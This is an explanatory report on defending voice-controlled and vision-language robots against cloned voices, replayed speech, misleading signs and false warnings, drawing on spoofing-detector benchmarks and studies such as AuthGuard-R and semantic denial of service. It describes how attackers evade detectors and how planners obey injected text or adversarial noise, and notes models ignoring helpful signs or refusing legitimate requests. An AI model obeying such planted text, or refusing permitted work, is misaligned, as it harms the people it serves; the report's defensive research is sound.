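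Some detectors work directly on the waveform, the series of air-pressure measurements that a microphone produces. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes two, RawNet2 and AASIST, that served as baselines in a public competition for spoofing detectors. RawNet2 receives four seconds of sound as 64,000 numbers. Its 20 filters split the sound into frequency bands, and later layers combine patterns across the bands and over time into a score. AASIST starts similarly but adds layers that relate evidence in particular frequency bands to evidence at particular moments.

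Other detectors build on a pretrained speech model such as wav2vec 2.0, which has learned the patterns of ordinary speech from many hours of unlabelled recordings. Engineers add a small classifier and train it on genuine and fake examples. The pretrained model's detailed representation of speech probably helps the classifier recognise fakes unlike those in its training set.

A detector can also learn shortcuts instead of analysing speech. If the fakes in a collection have different silences from the genuine recordings, the detector can separate them by the silences alone. *Assessing the Impact of Speaker Identity in Speech Spoofing Detection* (2026) therefore includes tests on recordings with the non-speech parts removed. Another possible shortcut is treating noisy recordings as fake, which might lead a detector to reject everyone in a busy corridor.

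The simplest way to combine the two checks is to accept an order only if it passes both speaker verification and the spoofing detector. Alternatively, a single model can classify speech as the enrolled person, another person or a fake. *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR* (2026) describes such a model, but the model's scores for some fakes still overlapped with those for genuine speech.

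A speaker verification model can sometimes detect clones without a separate detector. In *Audio Avatar Fingerprinting*, Gerstner (2026) tested TitaNet, a verification model trained without fake speech. When she compared genuine recordings with clones from one voice-conversion program, the genuine recording scored higher in about 98% of pairs. On fakes of celebrities and politicians collected online, the figure was 91%. Hong and colleagues found that verification accepted 43% to 83% of clones, but they used a different verification model and different cloning programs. They had also set their threshold to reject other people's natural voices, which doesn't guarantee that it rejects clones.

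### The equal error rate

Suppose a hospital tests a detector on ten genuine orders and ten clones. With a threshold of 0.6, the detector rejects one genuine order and accepts one clone. Both error rates are 10%, so that is its equal error rate. With a threshold of 0.4, it might accept all ten genuine orders but also three clones. The equal error rate makes detectors easier to compare, but a hospital may prefer a threshold that rejects fewer genuine orders or one that accepts fewer clones.

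Researchers find the equal error rate after a test, when they know which recordings were fake. A robot needs its threshold in advance. ASVspoof 5 showed how much this matters. The organisers assumed that 5% of recordings would be fake and that accepting a fake would cost ten times as much as rejecting genuine speech. They asked for, but did not require, scores equal to the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the recording would be if it were genuine and if it were fake. For such scores, the best threshold is

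τ = −ln[(1/10) × (0.95/0.05)] = −ln 1.9 ≈ −0.64

Several of the best teams instead submitted scores between 0 and 1, which are all above the organisers' threshold of −0.64, so their detectors would have accepted every fake. A team can correct this by rescaling the scores with labelled examples, but a hospital that installed such a detector without checking its threshold would have no protection against cloned voices.

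### ASVspoof 5 and newer results

The ASVspoof 5 organisers used English speech from a much larger and more varied group of speakers than in earlier rounds. The main test had 138,688 genuine recordings and 542,086 fakes, made with 16 attack methods that did not appear in the training data. The people who built the attacks could test and adjust them using stand-in detectors. Some attacks also used filters designed to fool the detector or the speaker verification system.

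The baselines did badly, with equal error rates of 36.0% for RawNet2 and 29.1% for AASIST. The lowest rate was 8.6% among teams restricted to the official training data and 2.6% among teams allowed to use outside data and pretrained models. Most of the leading entries in the second group used pretrained speech models.

Adding a weak spoofing detector to speaker verification hardly helped. Wang and colleagues scored each system, with lower scores for fewer and less serious errors. Speaker verification alone scored 0.687, and adding the detector AASIST lowered the score only to 0.681. The best entry scored 0.076. Like the other top entries, it combined a speaker verification system with a spoofing detector.

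Newer detectors have much lower reported error rates on the same recordings. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a company's report on its own detector, claims an equal error rate of 0.14%. It also quotes leaderboard figures of 0.38% to 0.79% for four other commercial detectors. These figures are not directly comparable with the 2024 results, because the competition had rules about training data and the later developers may have had longer to study the test.

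A detector that has a low error rate on one collection of recordings may do worse on another. The detector in *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) had an equal error rate of 0.03% on a collection of celebrity speech but 3.60% on ASVspoof 5. In *Speech DF Arena* (2025), Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues compared 15 detectors on 14 collections and found that many had high error rates on kinds of recording they had not trained on.

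*Teffic-Audio* (2026) explains that this leaderboard ranks detectors by their results with one threshold for all the collections. That is closer to a robot's situation than averaging each collection's equal error rate. Suppose a detector perfectly separates genuine from fake speech with a threshold of 0.7 in a quiet pharmacy and 0.3 in a noisy corridor. Its average equal error rate is zero, but no single threshold works in both places.

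### New generators and compressed sound

An attacker can choose a cloning program that the detector was not trained on. *SpeechFake* (2025) reports testing this with eight recent speech generators. Detectors trained on one generator had low error rates on its speech but gave inconsistent results on the others. Some were still accurate on a particular unfamiliar generator, so a new program does not always defeat a detector, but a hospital can't know in advance which programs will.

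A detector with a low average error rate can still do much worse on clones from a particular program. In the shared-encoder study, the equal error rate was 0.48% for clones from XTTS but 7.74% for clones from YourTTS, though both programs can copy a voice from a sample without further training. An attacker who could try several programs would choose the one that worked best. In *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems*, Kamel, Sood and colleagues (2025) conclude that spoofing detectors remain largely reactive and that attackers can redesign their methods to get past them.

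Compression can also hide the traces a detector uses, which matters for a robot that sends its sound to a server for checking. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) tested detectors on speech compressed with conventional methods such as MP3 and with neural codecs, which use a neural network to compress and rebuild the sound. One detector's equal error rate rose from 1.01% on the original recordings to an average of 51.2% after compression, no better than guessing. Neural codecs reduced accuracy far more than conventional ones, probably because they rebuild genuine speech in much the same way as a cloning program generates speech.

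Compression sometimes has a smaller effect. The shared-encoder detector's error rate stayed between 2.88% and 3.49% in ten of the compressed conditions in ASVspoof 5, including two with a neural codec, and rose to 4.48% in the most compressed one. A robot could avoid some of the problem by running the detector on uncompressed sound from its microphone.

### Replay through a loudspeaker

The combined test in ASVspoof 5 represented clones sent directly into a telephone system. An attacker in a hospital corridor would instead have to play the clone aloud, so it would reach the robot through a loudspeaker, the air and a microphone.

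In *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*, Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025) played genuine and synthetic speech through loudspeakers and recorded it with microphones, using 109 loudspeaker-microphone combinations. All six publicly available detectors they tested were less accurate on these recordings. They then retrained the best detector on several collections. The most successful version had an equal error rate of 4.7% on the original files and 18.2% on the replayed ones.

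The researchers tried to fix this version by adding room effects to its training data. They used measurements from the same rooms and equipment as in the test, an advantage the detector would not have in an unfamiliar building. Even so, the equal error rate on replayed speech fell only to 11.0%. The table shows the share of recordings that the detector accepted as genuine before and after this extra training. For synthetic speech, a lower figure is better.

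| Speech | Original file | Replayed | Original file, extra training | Replayed, extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 98.3% | 97.7% | 99.9% | 98.6% |
| Synthetic (Bark) | 17.4% | 59.3% | 17.0% | 43.1% |
| Synthetic (VITS) | 17.8% | 46.6% | 24.3% | 34.2% |
| Synthetic (XTTS v1.1) | 0% | 33.7% | 0.3% | 23.8% |
| Synthetic (XTTS v2) | 0% | 40.6% | 0.2% | 26.4% |

Replay through a loudspeaker made synthetic speech seem genuine to the detector but hardly changed the results for genuine speech. The detector accepted 97.7% of the replayed genuine recordings, which was correct because the test was only for whether a machine had generated the speech. A robot with the same detector would therefore probably accept an old recording of the pharmacist giving an order.

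Detecting a replayed recording of a real person is a separate task. The plan for an earlier competition, *ASVspoof 2021* (2021), included a test in which genuine speakers talked in a room and attackers replayed recordings in the same room. According to the *ASVspoof 2021* (2021) results paper, such attacks were difficult to detect in real, variable spaces. *ReplayFactor* (2026) proposes a detector that separately learns whether a person or a machine produced the speech and whether someone replayed it. A robot needs both checks because it should reject a replayed recording of the pharmacist as well as a clone.

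### Would the detector work on a robot?

None of the detector tests described here used a robot, so they don't show how motor noise, a moving microphone or a speaker several metres away would affect the results.

Müller and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about noise. When they added artificial noise to the original files without replaying them, the detector's accuracy on each kind of synthetic speech changed by no more than about three percentage points, and its accuracy on genuine speech did not change. However, the speech was always at least 30 times as powerful as the noise, and a motor a few centimetres from a robot's microphone could be much louder than the noise they added.

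Distance may matter more than steady noise. When a speaker moves from half a metre to four metres from the microphone, the power of the direct sound falls to about 1/64 of what it was, but the echoes in a room weaken much less, so they make up more of the recording. If echoes hide the traces of synthesis, as the replay results suggest, a clone could be harder to detect from farther away.

*When Fine-Tuning is Not Enough* includes noise and compression in its tests, but the researchers added these effects by computer. Its Hybrid Spoofed Audio Dataset (HSAD) contains cloned voices, other synthetic speech, genuine speech from 12 people, and hybrids that join human and synthetic speech in one recording. The researchers acknowledge that the dataset underrepresents distant microphones and people talking over one another.

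The HSAD results also show that an accuracy figure can be misleading. One general audio model was 93.67% accurate before any training on HSAD, even though it rejected every genuine recording. After training, it was 97% accurate overall but only 84% accurate on human speech. A robot using that detector would reject about one in six of the pharmacist's genuine orders.

These figures need caution. The paper describes four classes of equal size, only one of them genuine, so a detector that rejected all genuine speech could be right at most 75% of the time. The test recordings for the 93.67% result must have had a different mix of classes. The paper also gives the number of degraded recordings as 1,248 in some places and 41,044 in another.

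### Evidence from outside the voice

Hatami and colleagues argue that a detector alone should not decide whether a safety-critical system acts. The table compares other checks that a hospital could add.

| Check | What it can expose | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Liveness cues | Playback with no person speaking | A playback that imitates the cues |
| Direction of the sound | A distant loudspeaker or television | A phone in the hand of someone standing nearby |
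| Watermark | Speech from generators that add one | Speech from all other generators |
| Spoken challenge | A recording made in advance | A clone generated during the exchange |
| Second device | Even a perfect clone | An order from someone who controls the device |

Kamel and colleagues recount that recordings fooled early voice verification systems, so researchers have known since the 1990s that these systems need to check for a live speaker. Some newer methods model the human vocal tract to judge whether a person could physically have produced the sound. Others could detect the small bursts of air that some consonants create close to a microphone, but these fade within a short distance. A robot with a camera can also check whether someone's lips move in time with the words, unless the speaker wears a surgical mask.

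With two or more microphones, a robot can estimate the direction of a voice, because the sound reaches one microphone slightly earlier than the other. If the microphones are a distance d apart, the speed of sound is c, and the voice comes from an angle θ away from straight ahead, the delay is

Δt = d × sin θ / c

A robot with two microphones can estimate the direction of a voice from the delay between the sound reaching one microphone and the other. For microphones 10 centimetres apart and a voice 30 degrees from straight ahead, the delay is about 0.15 milliseconds. The robot can compare this direction with the positions of the people in its camera image. If the voice comes from a ceiling loudspeaker, the robot should not treat it as an order from the nurse in front of it. Echoes from hard corridor walls can make the estimate less reliable, and the direction alone does not identify who is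 speaking.

A watermark is a faint pattern that a speech generator adds to its output so that software can recognise the output later. An attacker can use a generator that doesn't add one, so finding no watermark does not show that a voice is human. Playback and compression might also damage the pattern. Watermarks would be more useful for speech that the hospital controls, for instance to stop robots from obeying the hospital's own recorded announcements.

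Some checks take too long to use during a conversation. Recordings can contain a faint hum from the electricity supply, and small changes in its frequency can help show when someone made the recording. According to Hatami and colleagues, this method needs 15 to 20 seconds of signal. That may be acceptable for investigating a suspicious order afterwards, but not for checking each request to open a door.

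### Asking the speaker to confirm

In a spoken challenge, the robot asks the speaker to repeat something unpredictable. If it chooses three words at random from a list of 1,000, there are a billion possible sequences, so an old recording is extremely unlikely to contain the right one. But text-to-speech software can produce any words the attacker types, and voice conversion can make him sound like someone else as he talks. A short time limit makes these attacks harder, but it also makes the challenge harder for people who speak slowly. A challenge also takes time, so the robot should not require one for every order.

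The robot can confirm an order without relying on the voice by sending a message to the pharmacist's registered phone or badge, where she approves or refuses it. An attacker with a perfect clone of her voice would still need her device. The message should state the whole order, such as "Package 1041 to Ward 7", so that she can notice a wrong destination. If the message shows only "Approve request?", she may mistake an attacker's order for her own and approve it.

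This method can also fail if she leaves her phone in another room, lends it to a colleague or approves requests out of habit. The connection may drop when she urgently needs the robot.

### What happens after ten attempts?

Suppose speaker verification accepts 80% of clones and the spoofing detector misses 10%. If their errors are independent, 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% of clones pass both. If every clone that fools the detector also fools speaker verification, 10% pass both.

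An 8% chance seems fairly low, but an attacker can try again. With ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.92¹⁰ = 57%

Attempts with the same file tend to succeed or fail together. If 8% of files always pass and the rest always fail, an attacker who tries one file ten times still has an 8% chance. Using new files, other cloning programs or a different position makes the attempts more independent. The attacker may also improve his chances by learning from each rejection. Attackers in ASVspoof 5 could learn this way from stand-in detectors.

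A limit of three attempts reduces the chance of success to 22% if the attempts are independent. It also gives the attacker less opportunity to experiment. The limit must apply to all the hospital's robots combined, or the attacker could make three attempts on each one.

If the robot locks the pharmacist's account after three failures, an attacker could block her orders by playing three bad clones. The robot should instead stop accepting her voice alone for a while and ask for confirmation on her phone. Her genuine orders can then still get through, and she learns from the failed attempts that someone may be imitating her.

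### Whose orders does the robot reject?

Two checks reject more genuine orders than one. If speaker verification rejects 2% of the pharmacist's orders and the detector independently rejects 3%, the robot rejects about 5% of them. She can repeat the order if a brief noise caused the rejection, but repeating it may not help if the cause is a cold or a lasting feature of her speech.

An average can hide this problem. A hospital robot might take equal numbers of orders from 100 staff. If it wrongly rejects 1% of orders from 95 of them and 21% from the other five, its overall false rejection rate is only 2%. But those five would have to repeat about one order in five, and a limit on attempts would affect them much more often than their colleagues.

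The benchmark results described here do not show how false rejections vary with accent, illness or speech impairment. There is reason to expect differences, because ASVspoof 5 uses English speech and all 12 speakers in HSAD were aged 19 to 38. The HSAD researchers warn that their speakers may not represent the wider variety of voices and that this can affect detection. *Linguistic Bias Mitigation for Spoofing Detection via Gradient Reversal* (2026) proposes a training method to reduce linguistic bias in detectors. A hospital would have to measure false rejections among its own staff, including people with hoarse voices, stammers and different accents.

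People who speak through a machine face a more basic difficulty, because a spoofing detector that works perfectly will reject them. A nurse who has lost her voice and uses a synthetic copy of it would be rejected every time. A watermark check may reject her too, if her device adds a watermark. Gerstner explicitly excludes this use of synthetic speech from her detection test, but she explores a possible alternative, which is to recognise who is controlling a synthetic voice from their manner of speaking. That would not help someone who types her words, because there is no spoken original to analyse. She needs another way to prove who she is, such as a badge, and the robot should offer it before she runs out of attempts.

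## How can a robot decide which signs and instructions to follow?

Suppose a passenger tells a self-driving car to drive straight on, and the car's planner then receives a camera image of a sign that contradicts the passenger. If the sign says "Road closed", the car should stop or find another way. If it is an advertisement with the words "Turn right", the car should drive on.

Detectors for altered signs and cloned voices can't determine whether a car should follow the advertisement, because the advertisement is genuine. The wording alone isn't enough either, since "turn right" is useful beside a roadblock, irrelevant on a sign for a car park, and dangerous if a stranger has put it at the edge of a cliff. A car can't obey all text, because it would follow the advertisement, or ignore all text, because it would drive into the closed road.

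### Reading text and using it

A trust boundary separates inputs that a system may obey from inputs that it should treat only as information. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* measures two mistakes, obeying misleading text and ignoring helpful text. The researchers gave seven vision-language models (VLMs) a user's request and a picture containing text, and asked for a plan. Some of the text was helpful, such as a notice that a microwave oven was out of use. The rest was misleading, such as an order to throw away the object that the user wanted moved.

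The researchers tested two kinds of agent, one that edited photographs (250 test cases) and one that planned household tasks for a robot (100 test cases). They compared each robot plan with the plan the user wanted and the plan the text called for. If it was closer to the text's plan, they counted the model as having followed the text, even if the robot plan did not carry out the whole instruction.

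In a separate reading test, most of the models detected the text in more than 80% of pictures. They used it in their plans much less often.

| Model | Followed misleading text | Followed helpful text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% | 45.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| InternVL3 8B | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL 7B | 0% | 3.0% |

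GPT-5 resisted every misleading instruction, but it also ignored about 96% of the helpful ones. A car that behaved this way would ignore the advertisement, but it would also drive past the "Road closed" sign. GPT-5 would still tie with DeepSeek-VL as the best model in the table if the models were ranked only by attack success rate.

The figures probably come from the photo editor, because some of them also appear in the researchers' other results for it. The researchers report that the household planner was more vulnerable. They also conclude that most models respond more to misleading text than to helpful text, but in this table only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did.

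A model with a low rate for plain text may still be vulnerable to more forceful text. When the researchers strengthened the misleading text, the most effective version raised GPT-4o's rate in the photo editor from 7.8% to 28.7%. Qwen2.5-VL stayed below 6% with every version, probably because text had so little effect on it to begin with.

### Separating observation from judgement

The simplest defence is a filter that treats any instruction or warning in the picture as an attack and removes it. The researchers compared such a filter with other defences, using plain text and the GPT-4o photo editor.

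| Defence | Followed misleading text | Followed helpful text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 55.9% |
| Text-reading software extracts the words for checking | 2.0% | 34.0% |
| A VLM transcribes the words | 2.4% | 70.7% |
| Filter removes all instructions and warnings | 0% | 0% |
| Separate observation and judgement | 1.1% | 99.0% |

Samarakoon and colleagues found that masking all text stopped every attack that used misleading notes on their robot's table, without reducing performance on the ordinary task. The main drawback is that masking also removes every helpful instruction. They acknowledge that their benchmark could not measure this because none of their commands required the robot to read a label.

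The researchers' own defence uses three model calls. The first, the observation step, lists all the text and symbols in the picture without deciding what to do about them. The second, the judgement step, compares this list with the user's request and with safety rules for the setting, then labels the text helpful or misleading. In the third, a planner produces the plan. If the text is labelled helpful, the planner follows it and no longer sees the user's request. If the text is labelled misleading, the software instructs the planner to ignore it.

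In the comparison of seven models, this defence cut GPT-4o's rate for misleading text from 8.0% to 0.7% and raised its rate for helpful text from 65% to 99%. The starting figures differ from those in the table above, although both sets seem to describe the same agent and plain text, so results without the defence evidently vary between runs. The improvement is large from either starting point.

Some models needed both steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed misleading text 36.0% of the time with observation alone, up from 5.5%, presumably because the list drew its attention to instructions it would otherwise have overlooked. It followed almost no text of either kind with judgement alone. With both steps, it followed 0.7% of the misleading text and all of the helpful text. GPT-4o did nearly as well with judgement alone, following 1.8% of the misleading text and 97.0% of the helpful text. DeepSeek-VL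 followed only 38% of the helpful text even with both steps, so the defence depends on how well the underlying model can judge.

Samarakoon and colleagues also tested a two-stage check, which they rate as 85% to 100% effective depending on the model. A simple warning in the prompt was 75% to 100% effective, much better than the warning in Li and Chen's virtual scenes, where attacks still succeeded more than 40% of the time. The two tests used different models, scenes and definitions of success, so a warning may not work as well on another robot.

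### From edited photographs to a moving robot

Most of the detailed results for the observation-and-judgement defence come from the photo editor. The "helpful" text there was copyright notices and requests not to change the picture, so the 99% figure shows only that GPT-4o respected such notices and isn't evidence that it would obey road signs. The researchers also report broader results across the photo editor and the household planner, where the average rate for misleading text fell to 2.46% and most models followed more than 95% of helpful text.

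The physical evidence consists of a few demonstrations. In one, a robot arm was asked to put a toy rabbit in a box, although a handwritten note warned that the paint was wet. The undefended GPT-4o planner ignored the note, but with the defence the robot raised an alert. In another scene, words in a nearby artwork made the undefended planner refuse a legitimate request, while the defended one completed it. The driving examples used edited street photographs, and the defended model ignored an advertisement and stopped for a road closure. The robot-arm tests show that the defence can work in physical scenes, but single demonstrations can't show how often it would fail.

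The defence was much weaker against instructions hidden in faint noise across the whole picture. The researchers computed this noise with full knowledge of Qwen2.5-VL. Misleading instructions succeeded in 85% to 94% of trials without the defence and in 34% to 56% with it. Ordinary JPEG compression reduced the rate to between 3% and 8%. It also destroyed nearly all the "helpful" instructions hidden in noise, but that would matter little to a robot because road authorities don't hide warnings this way.

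This weakness matters less for a robot than you might expect from the figures. Someone with a printed sign cannot change every pixel that a camera records, and the noise almost never worked on GPT-4o, a model the researchers had not used to compute it. The weakness would matter more if an attacker could get into the camera feed and knew which model the robot used.

Three calls also take longer than one. If each took a second, a car at 30 miles per hour would travel about 40 metres before it had a plan, compared with 13 metres for a single call. A hospital robot moving at one metre per second would travel only 3 metres. The researchers suggest training smaller models to observe and judge.

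A faster judge would still lack evidence of who put up a sign. The study's notice about a microwave oven is helpful if it is true, but a false note of the same kind, saying that a basket was out of use, was among the most successful attacks in Samarakoon and colleagues' experiment. A judge given only the words and the user's request may well label both helpful. The planner would then drop the request and follow the false note.

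### Permission checks outside the model

A permission check takes the decision about which instructions to follow away from the model. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a hospital robot ordered to take medicine from the pharmacy to Nurse Station 101. On the way, its camera reads a notice that the station is closed and that packages should go to Station 103. The model changes the destination. The new route involves no collision, speeding or dangerous movement, so a safety monitor approves it, and the medicine goes to a place nobody authorised.

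Chepuri and Srivastava call this safety-compliant mission hijacking. They define it with three values, each of which is either 1 or 0:

hijacking = executable × safe × (1 − authorised)

The trip to Station 103 is executable and safe but not authorised, so the result is 1 × 1 × (1 − 0) = 1.

To prevent this, AuthGuard-R turns the user's request into a structured mission before the robot sets off. The mission names the robot and lists the permitted actions, objects and areas, along with limits such as speed and an expiry time. The operator checks it and adds a digital signature. During the trip, the model can propose any action, but a small conventional program compares each proposal with the signed mission. A second program checks physical safety, and the robot acts only if both approve:

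execute = authorised AND safe

The program also records where each piece of information came from, and the source determines what the information may change.

| Source | What it may do |
|---|---|
| Authenticated operator | Create or change an ordinary mission |
| Authorised supervisor | Approve exceptional or high-risk actions |
| Trusted position and state sensors | Update facts such as the robot's location |
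| Text seen by the camera, nearby speech, retrieved documents | Describe the surroundings, but not change the mission |
| Language model | Propose actions, but not grant permission |

Signs can still help the robot under these rules. If a sign marks a corridor as closed, the robot can use another corridor that the mission permits. If Station 101 really is closed, the operator can sign a new mission. The signature also protects against an attack that no camera check would cover. Nagaraja and colleagues describe an attacker who alters a task in a compromised queue before the robot receives it. The altered task would no longer match its signature.

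Chepuri and Srivastava tested two planners, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B, with instructions that supposedly came from signs, speech or notes. Claude proposed an unauthorised action in 18.3% of trials with fixed attack texts and 20.0% when another model revised the texts after each attempt. For Qwen, the figures were 83.3% and 60.0%. In total, the planners proposed 109 unauthorised actions in 240 trials, and AuthGuard-R rejected all of them.

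That perfect score mainly shows that the program worked as designed. If the signed destination is Station 101 and the model proposes Station 103, a correct comparison must reject the proposal. The test used no robot or simulator, and the main test of usefulness had only seven legitimate actions. The program accepted all seven, but a program that wrongly rejected a third of legitimate actions would still accept all seven about 6% of the time.

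An early trial showed that an incomplete mission is a more likely source of failure. The designers meant the robot to return to base only when its battery was low, but they had left that condition out of the signed mission, so the program accepted an unnecessary return. After they added the condition, it rejected the same action. A hospital would have to write its missions carefully, since narrowing a mission permits fewer attacks but makes the robot ask for help more often.

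A permission check also relies on facts that it cannot verify. If someone has swapped two package labels, the program approves delivery of the wrong medicine. If the robot mistakes Room 103 for Room 101, the program may approve a delivery to the wrong room. If a cloned voice persuades the dispatcher to sign a false mission, the program enforces it.

### False warnings that keep a robot stopped

An attacker may want the robot to do nothing. Designers train and instruct robots to respond to warnings, so an attacker can stop one with a false warning, without requesting anything dangerous. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, tested short orders to stop and reports of hazards. They gave four models pictures of household scenes and the supposed speech as text rather than audio, then recorded the next action each model chose for a simulated robot.

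The researchers tried seven sets of instructions on the models. The table shows how often the five most effective phrases made the models stop the robot, averaged over the four models.

| Instruction to the model | False warnings that stopped the robot |
|---|---|
| Trust what the microphone hears | 67.6% |
| Obey only registered voices | 57.8% |
| Check the warning against the picture | 30.6% |
| Become cautious instead of stopping | 24.2% |
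| Reason through four checks first | 22.0% |
| Treat all sound as unreliable | 11.7% |
| Require three warnings within five seconds | 9.1% |

The instruction to obey only registered voices did little because a model cannot recognise a voice from a transcript. Checking the picture helps only with claims about things a camera can see. Across all the tests with a single phrase, reports of a spill on the floor stopped the robot 2.4% of the time, compared with 10.9% for reports of a fault inside a motor.

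Telling the four models to distrust all sound also made them miss genuine hazards, with each responding to fewer than 7%. Qwen3-VL still lost time to attacks. It stopped the robot in only 10% of them, but in another 88% it acknowledged the warning instead of continuing the task. Qwen3-VL often stalled without an attack too, so Steinberg and Gal attribute about 31.5 percentage points of this delay to the attack itself.

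Two different warnings often worked better than the same warning twice. Qwen3-VL's stop rate was 90.0% with two different warnings and 45.8% with a repeated one. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rates were close, at 77.5% and 75.0%. The researchers suggest that models treat different warnings as independent evidence of an emergency. This is sensible when the warnings come from separate sensors, but here one attacker supplied both.

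Steinberg and Gal recommend checking the speaker's identity before the transcript reaches the model. Labeling the speech for the model is not enough. When the software marked the operator's speech as verified and the attacker's as unknown, the stop rate for InternVL3.5 fell from 11.8% to 4.9%, but the rates for Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL rose slightly. A separate program would have to enforce the distinction between verified and unknown speakers, but they did not test one.

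A robot should obey an order to stop without first checking who gave it, because a visitor whose foot is in its path has no registered voice. Anyone should be able to stop the robot briefly, but there should be a limit on how long an unconfirmed warning can hold it. If the robot stops for 10 seconds while its sensors check the area, an attacker who plays one warning a minute stops it for a sixth of its working time. If it waited five minutes for staff after each warning, the same attacker could keep it stopped all day. After several warnings with no sign of danger, the robot could call someone and continue slowly.

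### Physical limits on harm

A slow robot can take that risk because a collision would do less damage. Its kinetic energy is

E = ½mv²

where m is its mass and v its speed. A 100-kilogram robot has 50 joules at one metre per second and 12.5 joules at half that speed. A separate controller can enforce the speed limit whatever the language model proposes.

| Physical limit | What it prevents | What it does not prevent |
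|---|---|---|
| Maximum speed | High-energy collisions, if the controller works | A slow delivery to the wrong ward |
| Collision avoidance | Driving into people and objects that the sensors detect | Following a clear route to a forbidden room |
| No access to an action | Opening a cupboard that the robot cannot unlock | Misusing anything it can reach |

Removing access is the most dependable of these limits because it doesn't require the robot to recognise an attack. A delivery robot with no arm cannot take medicine from a shelf, whatever is written on a sign. But a robot still needs the abilities its job requires, and someone can misuse them, for example by getting a robot that carries medicine to take it to the wrong person.

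Chepuri and Srivastava constructed 11 unauthorised actions that broke no safety rule, including changes of destination and object. A safety check used alone accepted all 11. They chose the actions to pass that check, so the result does not show how common such attacks are. It does show that a safety check can work correctly and still allow unauthorised actions.

In their survey of attacks on robots, Liu and colleagues also catalogued 61 studies of defences. They found that these studies concentrate on checking actions and monitoring robots while they run. Such checks can stop an unsafe movement however the attacker caused it. To detect a robot that is moving safely but to the wrong hospital ward, they also need a trustworthy record of its task.

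### Can a robot ask strangers to prove who they are?

The researchers who misled a small robot car with printed signs argue that authentication works only in restricted settings. A household can register its members with a smart speaker, but nobody can register everyone who might need to direct a car on a public street or a robot in a disaster zone. They also reject ignoring text and gestures, because self-driving cars already struggle with road workers who direct traffic by hand or with signs. They think a robot must judge whether an instruction suits its situation and task.

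The objection is strong against a rule that every instruction needs a signature, but weaker against AuthGuard-R, which requires one only for the mission. A road worker doesn't need to prove who he is to make a car stop or take a detour, because neither changes the passenger's destination. The car can treat his sign as a reason to restrict what it does, but refuse if he tells it to take the passenger to another town.

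Some strangers have legitimate authority to permit actions as well as restrict them. A police officer may wave a car through a red light, or a road worker may direct it into the opposite lane. If the car refuses, it blocks the road, but if it obeys anyone in a bright jacket, an impostor can send it into danger. Cones and a queue of drivers following the instruction make it more plausible, but an attacker can put out cones too. The car could creep forward with its collision avoidance on or ask a remote operator, but neither is always quick enough, and the objection remains unanswered for these cases.

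In a hospital, most people who are allowed to change a robot's delivery are staff the hospital already knows. The hospital can therefore require authentication for a new destination without much loss, though it cannot do so for warnings, requests to move aside or directions from firefighters.

### A decision table for the hospital robot

Chepuri and Srivastava suggest that ordinary trips need one approval, entering a restricted area may need two, and disabling a safety device may need approval from several people. The table below extends this idea to signs and speech. It requires more confirmation when a false instruction could do more harm or when staff could not undo the result.

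| Instruction and source | Can staff undo the result? | Harm if it is false | Required confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone says "stop" or reports a hazard | Yes, by restarting the robot | Delay, which matters more for urgent medicine | None to stop; a sensor check or a member of staff before continuing |
| Anyone asks the robot to move aside | Yes | A few seconds' delay | None, if the space is clear |
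| A sign says a corridor is closed | Yes | A longer trip | None for a permitted detour; staff if there is no other route |
| A sign identifies a ward | Yes, until someone takes the package | Delivery to the wrong ward | A match with the hospital's map before the handover |
| A sign or a stranger gives a new destination | Yes, until someone takes the package | A patient may receive the wrong medicine | A new signed order from authorised staff |
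| The pharmacist's voice gives a new destination | Yes, until someone takes the package | The same, if the voice is a clone | Approval on her registered device, with the whole order displayed |
| Someone asks the robot to open its medicine compartment | No, once the medicine is gone | Theft or treatment of the wrong patient | The recipient's badge and a match between package and order |
| Anyone asks the robot to film a private room | Not reliably, once someone has copied the film | Loss of privacy | An operator and a supervisor |
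| Anyone asks the robot to turn off collision avoidance | No, if someone is injured | Serious injury | Several authorised people; never a sign or a voice alone |

Under the table's rules, unverified sources can make the robot more cautious but cannot authorize new actions. A false closure sign can therefore delay the medicine but cannot change its destination. An attacker could still put closure signs in every permitted corridor, so the robot should report repeated or unusual closures.

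Asking for confirmation only at important points keeps the work manageable for staff. Suppose a robot passes 1,000 signs a day and receives two genuine changes of destination. At 15 seconds each, staff would need more than four hours to confirm every sign, but only 30 seconds to confirm the two changes. People are also more likely to read requests carefully if they get two a day instead of 1,000.

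The hardest case is an urgent change when the pharmacist cannot answer. The hospital can name other staff who may sign the order, such as the nurse in charge of the ward. If none of them responds within a set time, the robot should keep the compartment locked and call for someone to collect the medicine by hand.

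## Has this happened outside the laboratory, and what do the rules require?

Cars on public roads have repeatedly misidentified pictures and other objects as signs or signals. In most known cases, nobody was trying to cause the error.

### Accidents

One of the best-documented accidental cases involved a billboard that reminded drivers to stop for school buses and included a picture of a stop sign. According to Jalopnik's *This Billboard That Confuses Tesla Autopilot Is A Good Reminder*, it made Andy Weedman's Tesla Model 3 repeatedly brake in the middle of a road. Weedman filmed the car stopping for it.

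The evidence for a similar case is weaker. The OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Burger King Logo for Stop Sign* (2020), an entry in a public AI incident monitor, describes a Tesla that slowed and stopped for a restaurant's roadside logo. Nobody was hurt, and Burger King used the mistake in an advertising campaign. The Next Web reported the story cautiously in *Burger King is exposing a Tesla Autopilot bug* (2020) because it came from that campaign.

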